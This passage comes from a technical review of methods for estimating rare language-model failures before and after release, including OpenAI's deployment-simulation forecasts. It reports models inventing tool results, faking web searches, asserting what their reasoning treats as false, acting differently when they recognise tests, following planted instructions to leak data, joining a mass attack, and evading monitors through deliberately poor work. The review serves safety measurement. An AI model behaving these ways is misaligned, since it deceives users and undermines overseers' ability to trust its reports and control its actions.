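That assumption failed in the file-conversion task. The original prompt invites a well-known mistake, loading a file in a way that can run malicious code. But the eight failures in 100,000 direct samples at the latest checkpoint were of a different kind: the code loaded the file safely but failed the test because it didn't handle an error. ALE's estimate was eight times too low. An underestimate makes sense, because the kind of failure that declines more slowly will eventually become the most common, and the line fitted higher up doesn't include it.

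ALE also needs the full next-token probabilities of both checkpoints, so outside testers can rarely use it on commercial models. All the evidence comes from one model, a few fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### Splitting partial responses

A one-in-a-million event may be the result of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Splitting methods copy partial responses that have already taken some of those steps, and the model continues each copy separately. The tester changes only the number of copies, so the model's probabilities stay the same.

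*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation. Suppose we start 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look ordinary and two look as if they might turn toxic. We resample each group to 50 responses and divide the group's total weight equally among them. Each ordinary response then has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and each risky one 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five of the risky responses end up toxic and no others do, the estimated toxicity rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. The method usually regroups and resamples many times before the responses are complete.

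The estimate is right on average however we group the partial responses, because resampling keeps each group's total weight the same. But a bad grouping can make the estimate much noisier. A toxicity score may be nearly useless after the first few words, when nothing toxic has appeared yet. Liu and colleagues therefore group partial responses by the model's internal activations at first and switch to the toxicity score later.

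They tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about 1 million direct samples gave a toxicity rate of 1.24 × 10^-5. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best version's estimates averaged 1.29 × 10^-5, with a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10^-5. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10^-5, so it would need a little more than twice as many samples to be as precise. Grouping by toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling, and random grouping did worse still.

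This is a modest gain, and a single run is still very unreliable. The average's closeness to the direct rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the direct rate comes from only about 13 toxic stories and has a 95% interval from 0.7 × 10^-5 to 2.1 × 10^-5. Liu and colleagues also ran the altered-copy method, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5, larger than direct sampling would have given. The method's advantage evidently depends a lot on the model and the behavior.

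The tests on Llama-3.1-8B used requests with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. These rates are high enough to measure directly with a few thousand samples, so the results don't show whether splitting works for rare failures in a modern model.

Splitting has an advantage if the definition of failure changes later. After one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The change raised the true rate from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. The altered-copy estimate became 58% too low because the copy's samples were concentrated on the original kind of failure. The estimate from splitting with internal activations was within about 2% of the directly measured rate.

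### Random walks through whole responses

Dorman and colleagues start with a complete response and repeatedly edit it. At each step, they cut the response at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. They choose the acceptance rule so that, after enough steps, the chain visits each response in proportion to

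p(y) × exp(−λ φ(y))

where φ(y) is a score, such as how hard the response is to read. A negative λ pushes the chain toward high scores. The researchers run chains at several values of λ so that the ranges of scores overlap, then combine them by importance sampling. The overlaps allow them to estimate the normalizing constant for each λ, which they need for the weights.

They compared this method with 4.2 million direct samples from TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters, using about the same number of generated tokens for each. The chains reached readability scores that never appeared in the direct samples and whose estimated densities were orders of magnitude lower. Many of the hardest texts were strings of repeated syllables, which had fairly high probability under the model once the repetition had started. A tester may find such examples as useful as the estimate, since they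 can help in deciding what a filter should look for.

The method needs a score that changes gradually. A yes-or-no verdict from the judge doesn't show whether an edit brought the response closer to a failure, so the chain may run for a very long time before finding one. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a substitute score that varies smoothly and is closely related to the behavior. Such a score may be hard to define for some failures, such as an agent deleting a database.

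### When the rare event is a prompt

Wu and Hilton study how often a random prompt makes one particular token the model's top choice, a problem they call low probability estimation. They tested their methods on 256 tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 for each combination of three small transformers and eight ways of generating prompts. They estimated the true probabilities by sampling 4.3 billion prompts directly. A token with probability 10^-9 would be the top choice for only about four of those prompts, so the estimates at that end are rough.

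Wu and Hilton tested two families of methods, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that budget, direct sampling has about an even chance of missing a token with a probability of 10^-5, and will almost certainly miss one with a probability of 10^-9.

Their importance sampling methods generate prompts from a distribution in which the token is more likely to come out on top. The simpler method raises the probability of each prompt token according to its average effect on the target token's logit. It treats every position in the prompt separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two prompt tokens match. The other method samples whole prompts x in proportion to

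p(x) × exp(M(x)/T)

where M(x) is the target token's logit and T is a constant. This has the same form as the best possible result of reward training, with the logit as the reward. A Markov chain explores these prompts by changing one token at a time.

Their other family of methods, activation extrapolation, works without finding a prompt that produces the target token. It collects the model's final internal activations on ordinary prompts and estimates how often such activations would give the target token the highest logit. A simple version measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one on each prompt and fits a bell curve to those gaps. A more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial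 ones.

Suppose a token needs an unusual value in both parts, and each value has a probability of 10^-4. QLD can estimate a joint probability of 10^-8 from about seven examples of each value. But this estimate assumes the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two values never occur together, to 10^-4, if they always do.

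Importance sampling generally gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat a baseline that assigned the same best-fitting probability to every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling doesn't work when its search can't find inputs that cause the failure. A hidden trigger phrase, for example, could be so hard to find that importance sampling would estimate a rate of zero. Activation extrapolation might still give a useful estimate, but only if the activations on ordinary prompts contain some sign of the failure.

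### How should underestimates count?

To compare methods, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura-Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss function Wu and Hilton used to score estimates depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so an estimate that is ten times too low gets the same loss at 10^-5 as at 10^-9. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a tester who is unsure of the probability gets the lowest expected loss by reporting an honest estimate. Underestimates get a larger loss than overestimates: 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester facing an unknown rate couldn't do.

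Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is:

∫ from p to e of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−c) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. If we ignore ε, setting c to 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 penalizes an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high. Larger values of c penalize underestimates more. They also rescale the loss so that errors on rarer tokens count about as much as errors on more common ones.

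One estimator applies splitting to a model's activations. It starts with a population of typical activations and keeps those that pass a threshold for how close they are to making the target token the model's top choice. It then copies the survivors, moves the copies at random, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so the estimate will be biased if that distribution is wrong in the tail.

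When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could score better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no suitable prompt. Wu and Hilton's adjustment replaced such zeros with positive numbers before scoring, so the zeros don't contradict their ranking.

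It makes sense for a developer to prefer overestimates when a missed failure could be catastrophic. The developer could get one by adding an explicit margin to the more accurate estimate, rather than relying on QLD's bias. Nobody chose that bias as a safety margin, and its size may differ for another model.

The activation methods all need access to the model's internals. RARETRAP, the method that Eshra and colleagues used to study extremely long and repetitive responses, needs only the model's responses, so it can be used on commercial models. Length suits such a method because, unlike a yes-or-no judgment, it shows when a prompt is partway to producing an extreme response.

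### How the methods compare

The table lists the smallest rates that researchers could compare with direct counts. Many of the methods also give smaller estimates that nobody has checked.

| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Smallest rate checked | Models | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Sample | Model weights | About 10^-4 | Five open models, mostly 7 to 8 billion parameters | Copy misses a kind of failure |
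| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Sample | Token probabilities of two checkpoints | About 10^-5 | Qwen3-8B | Log failure rate isn't a straight line |
| Splitting responses (Liu and colleagues) | Sample | Partial responses, plus activations for the best version | About 10^-5 | 33 million parameters; 8 billion only for rates above 10^-3 | Groups don't predict failure |
| Markov chains (Dorman and colleagues) | Sample | Partial responses and a gradual score | About 10^-6 | 8 million parameters | Chain hasn't run long enough |
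| Reweighted prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Prompt | Model weights | 10^-9 | 1 to 4 layers | Search finds no failing prompt |
| QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Prompt | Activations | 10^-9 | 1 to 4 layers | Parts aren't independent |
| Splitting activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Prompt | Activations | 10^-9 | 1 to 4 layers | Fitted distribution is wrong in the tail |

The rates of 10^-9 are for a single token after a random string, a much simpler event than a harmful response to a realistic request. For whole responses from a model of useful size, the best evidence covers rates down to about 10^-5. A failure at that rate would happen about 26,000 times in a day of 2.6 billion queries.

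### Checking an estimate without brute force

A direct test is useful even if it is too small to measure the rate. If 100,000 direct samples contain no failures, the rate is probably below 3 × 10^-5, so an estimate of 10^-3 must be wrong. The tester can also try the method where failures are common enough to count directly, such as on a milder version of the response or an earlier checkpoint. Success there is encouraging, but the rarer failures may be of a different kind.

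One built-in check on importance sampling is that the average weight of all samples, including the safe ones, should be close to 1, because Σ q(y) × p(y)/q(y) is the sum of the original model's probabilities, which is 1. An average far from 1 can reveal a faulty calculation or a very poor substitute. The check won't reveal the missing failure B in the earlier example, because missing B changes the average by only 0.00008.

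Testers can also calculate the effective sample size of the failures:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

This equals the number of failures if all the weights are the same and falls toward 1 if one failure has nearly all the weight. In the earlier example, it is about 500 when the sample contains no B and 1.05 when it contains one. A low value is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but the value can be high even when the substitute hasn't produced every kind of failure.

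Repeating the estimate with a different substitute can reveal an error. Reichherzer and colleagues did this by moving the sampling setting along the line between checkpoints. At one setting, all 35 reweighted estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. One step further, the median error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single response had contributed 99.1% of that estimate at the previous setting, and it was missing from the new batch. Even without the direct count, a tester could have noticed the sudden drop in the estimate.

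Comparing two methods with different assumptions provides a stronger check. ALE produces an extrapolated and a reweighted estimate from the same batch. In the encryption task, these differed by a factor of 100, a clear warning even without the direct count. Agreement between the estimates is less informative. For the latest checkpoint in the file-conversion task, they were within a factor of three, but both were far too low because the batch contained few of the failures that mattered.

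The main question with Markov chains is whether they have run long enough. Dorman and colleagues ran several chains independently and discarded results where the chains disagreed too much. They also compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from the first half of each. Some estimates in the far tail changed by almost their full value, so the researchers think they probably have the right order of magnitude but are not precise. Independent chains can still agree on a wrong answer if none of them has found an important group of responses.

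A tester can also check a measurement method by planting a failure with a known rate, for example by training a copy of the model to misbehave on a phrase that appears in one prompt in 10 million. If the method reports a rate of zero, it would probably miss a real failure of that kind too. Finding the planted failure is weaker evidence of how the method would do on real ones, since they may be better hidden.

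## How well do estimates made before release match behavior afterwards?

Estimates made before release can come close to the rates developers measure afterwards, but only for failures common enough to appear in the sample, and even then some are far off. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and checked the forecasts against real conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

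### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, starts from real conversations with the current model. The researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and a judge counts the known kinds. The share of responses that show a behavior is the forecast of that behavior's rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations with it.

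Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API requests, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

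For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, so they don't test estimates made entirely before release.

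The table shows seven of the 20 behaviors, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's measured rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
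| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The second row is a clear success, because the simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. The worst failure is in the last row, for calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted a large fall, but the behavior tripled.

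Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviors are hundreds of times more common than others, and a method that repeated the previous model's rates would probably also get a high correlation.

The comparison with the previous model's rates is a harder test. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the measured rate q with the formula

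−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. Common behaviors have the most influence on this average. The simulation's big loss on false statements and its big gain on tool results almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining deficit. Without that one forecast, the two methods would be close to a tie.

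The simulation did better than the previous rate where rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much. Selecting the large changes afterwards also puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, because it was off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of those cases.

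The forecast and the measured rate both depend on the same judge, so some of the judge's mistakes can cancel. If the judge misses half of all failures in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while both are half the true rate. False alarms can also hide forecast errors. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000, the simulated responses contain only 1 per 100,000, and the judge adds 20 false alarms per 100,000 to each. The reported rates are then 30 and 21 per 100,000, so a tenfold error looks like a factor of 1.4.

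The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above about one in 35,000, and their audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. However, the conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behavior that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence for this is that the audit, run in hindsight on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. Calculator hacking is only one behavior and a fairly common one, and rarer or subtler behaviors may be harder to detect.

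### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation treats the model differently from the real product, or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / measured rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / measured rate)

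Both rates in the first factor come from simulations of GPT-5.4, so that factor reflects only the effect of the changed prompts. The second factor compares simulated and real responses to the same mix of prompts, so it reflects the effect of an unfaithful environment. The factors can offset each other, so a forecast can be right by accident if changed prompts double it and an unfaithful environment halves it.

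The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to sample responses and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can correct software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

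Changes in prompts still matter. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. Because of this variation, the rate after release depends on which weeks the developer measures, and forecasts might improve if developers used only the most recent conversations.

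### Why don't tests with hard prompts give rates?

Many of OpenAI's tests use real prompts that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates on those tests don't represent ordinary use. They can even move in the opposite direction from the overall failure rate.

Suppose an old model always fails on one prompt in 10,000, and a developer builds a test from those prompts. The new model fails on only a tenth of them, so the failure rate on the test drops from 100% to 10%. But the new model also fails on one prompt in 2,000 that the old model handled well. Its overall failure rate is about five times the old one, and the test misses the increase because it contains none of the prompts that caused it.

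Williams and colleagues tried to convert hard-prompt results into rates. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating the log of the test result to the log of the measured rate for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses to the hard prompts about non-violent crime, which led to an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The measured rate was 11.4, and the simulation's estimate was 12.0.

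The simulation was also better at predicting the direction of change. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremist content, where every model scored 0% and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases came from older releases that were simulated after their outcomes were available.

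For GPT-5.4's rates, the evidence against hard prompts changed as the researchers revised the analysis. The forecasts from before the release beat the hard-prompt estimates in seven of nine categories, but the difference in average score was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The April forecasts beat them in eight of nine (p = 0.006). The researchers then corrected a mistake that had weakened the hard-prompt estimates, after which the simulation beat them in six of nine (p = 0.047). They don't call this final result confirmatory, because they had seen the outcomes before making the correction.

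Hard prompts are much better than ordinary conversations for collecting failures to study or train on. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the hard prompts about hate, roughly 150 times its measured rate in real conversations, which was about one hateful response in 2,600. A developer can therefore get examples from a few hundred hard prompts.

### What happens when a model recognizes a test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently from the way it behaves with users. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. If a model recognizes a share g of test cases, the test measures

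(1 − g) × rate when unaware + g × rate when aware

A model might misbehave in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect it is being tested and 0.1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of test cases but only 5% of real conversations, its failure rate will be 0.11% in testing and 0.96% in deployment. Running more test cases would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.11%. Tests can also overestimate the failure rate, since a model may act carelessly when it thinks nothing in a test is real.

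Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with six groups of traditional tests. They measured whether a separate copy of the model could recognize a test when asked. They also used two measures of what GPT-5.2 wrote in its own reasoning.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the case as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
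| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning considers how graders or overseers work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The first row shows that traditional tests look different from real use, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions, but it doesn't show that the model noticed this without being asked. The other two rows are better evidence of unprompted noticing, though they miss any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were much closer to real ones than the alignment tests were.

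Models suspected they were being tested slightly less often in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises, which also happen in real use, make a model suspect a test.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, networks and other systems that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the tool responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

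To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, its misalignment rates were close to those in the real traffic.

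OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 54,218 internal coding tasks described earlier. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be sampling noise, but the models found this simulation less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model voiced suspicion. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, though Astra may sometimes have had suspicions it didn't write down.

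### Failures too rare to simulate

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.6 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 13,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

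They suggest stratified sampling as a remedy. The developer divides conversations into groups, or strata, and simulates more from the groups where failures are likely. If group s makes up a share W_s of all traffic and has an observed failure rate p̂_s, the overall estimate is

Σ W_s p̂_s

Multiplying by W_s corrects for the oversampling, much as the weights do in importance sampling. With n_s samples from group s, the variance of the estimate is Σ W_s² p_s(1 − p_s)/n_s.

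Suppose 0.1% of conversations are risky, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those and never in the rest. The overall failure rate is then one in 10 million. If the developer simulates 500,000 risky conversations, the model will fail in about 50, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 14%.

But the developer doesn't know that the other 99.9% of conversations never fail. If another 500,000 simulations from that group contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still six in a million, 60 times the rate the developer has measured. Stratified sampling is therefore good at measuring a risk the developer knows how to look for, but much weaker at ruling out others.

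The developer also has to find the risky conversations. Collecting 500,000 from a group that makes up 0.1% of traffic means sorting through 500 million. A method like OpenAI's LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating, could do the sorting. But sorting won't help if a failure depends on a new ability or tool that users of the old model never had.

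### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Outside researchers can replay public conversations, though not OpenAI's private ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compiled WildChat, a public set of 1 million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final responses to 100,000 of these conversations.

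Simulations based on public WildChat conversations had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. Predictions from the WildChat results about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior were right 63.9% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. An outsider would also usually lack access to the model's private reasoning. When the judge couldn't see that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

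In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the check to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors they considered most connected to agents, such as claiming to work in the background. These larger errors are unsurprising, since WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages.

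They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For 11 of these models, they had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored OpenAI's models. Two tests can also agree because both measure general quality, so this is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. Of these estimates, only OpenAI's have a published check against private traffic. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better because its conversations came from ChatGPT.

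### Why failures after release aren't independent

Even a correct failure rate can give a poor forecast of the number of failures, because users and models respond to what has already happened. Someone who gets a refusal may try again. Suppose 1,000 people send a request with an elicitation probability of 1%. If each sends it once, about 10 will get a harmful response. If each retries until it works, up to ten attempts in total, about 96 will, assuming the attempts are independent. The rate per response is still 1%, but the request now makes up a larger share of traffic. A simulation based on a more permissive model's conversations would miss this increase, because users of that model had less reason to retry.

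Retries within one conversation often aren't independent either, because one misunderstanding can produce several wrong answers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicenter was. The assistant described a different earthquake, and repeated the mistake each time the user questioned the answer.

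New uses change the mix of prompts more gradually. A new tool, a news event or the start of a school term can make a once-rare request common. People also bring harder and riskier tasks to better models, and these tasks may be very rare in conversations with earlier models.

Many copies of one model can also fail together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Copies of a model have the same weights and often similar instructions, and if they can exchange messages, bad behavior can spread from one to the others. Failures then come in clusters, as they do when prompts are copied, so even a large test may contain none.

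Replaying tasks one at a time can't measure how agents influence each other, so OpenAI has started to build separate tests. In one, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to leak private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI notes that none of its measurements cover agents that work for the same user in the same coding program, although it had seen such agents contact each other in internal testing.

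### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real traffic is the only way to check a forecast, and it can find failures that nobody thought to forecast. Sheahan had models search for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behavior in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. A judge that saw only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem, which became clear when the user complained about losing all their data.

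This approach works less well for misuse, because someone who gets the harmful instructions they wanted has no reason to complain. Sheahan's search found a user getting help with what looked like a romance scam, but only because the messages also expressed distress, and she calls it a fortunate catch.

OpenAI uses a model to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions in all external traffic that involves tools. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are obvious even without the reasoning. Deliberately poor work is much harder to identify because it can look like an honest mistake, and Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. The measured rate of such behavior may therefore be too low, in which case a forecast that matches it would also be too low.

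A forecast can also look wrong because the developer acted on it. If a simulation predicts 200 cases per 100,000 and the developer fixes the problem before release, the measured rate might be 20. To judge the forecast fairly, the developer would have to rerun the simulation on the corrected model and compare the result with the rate in real traffic.
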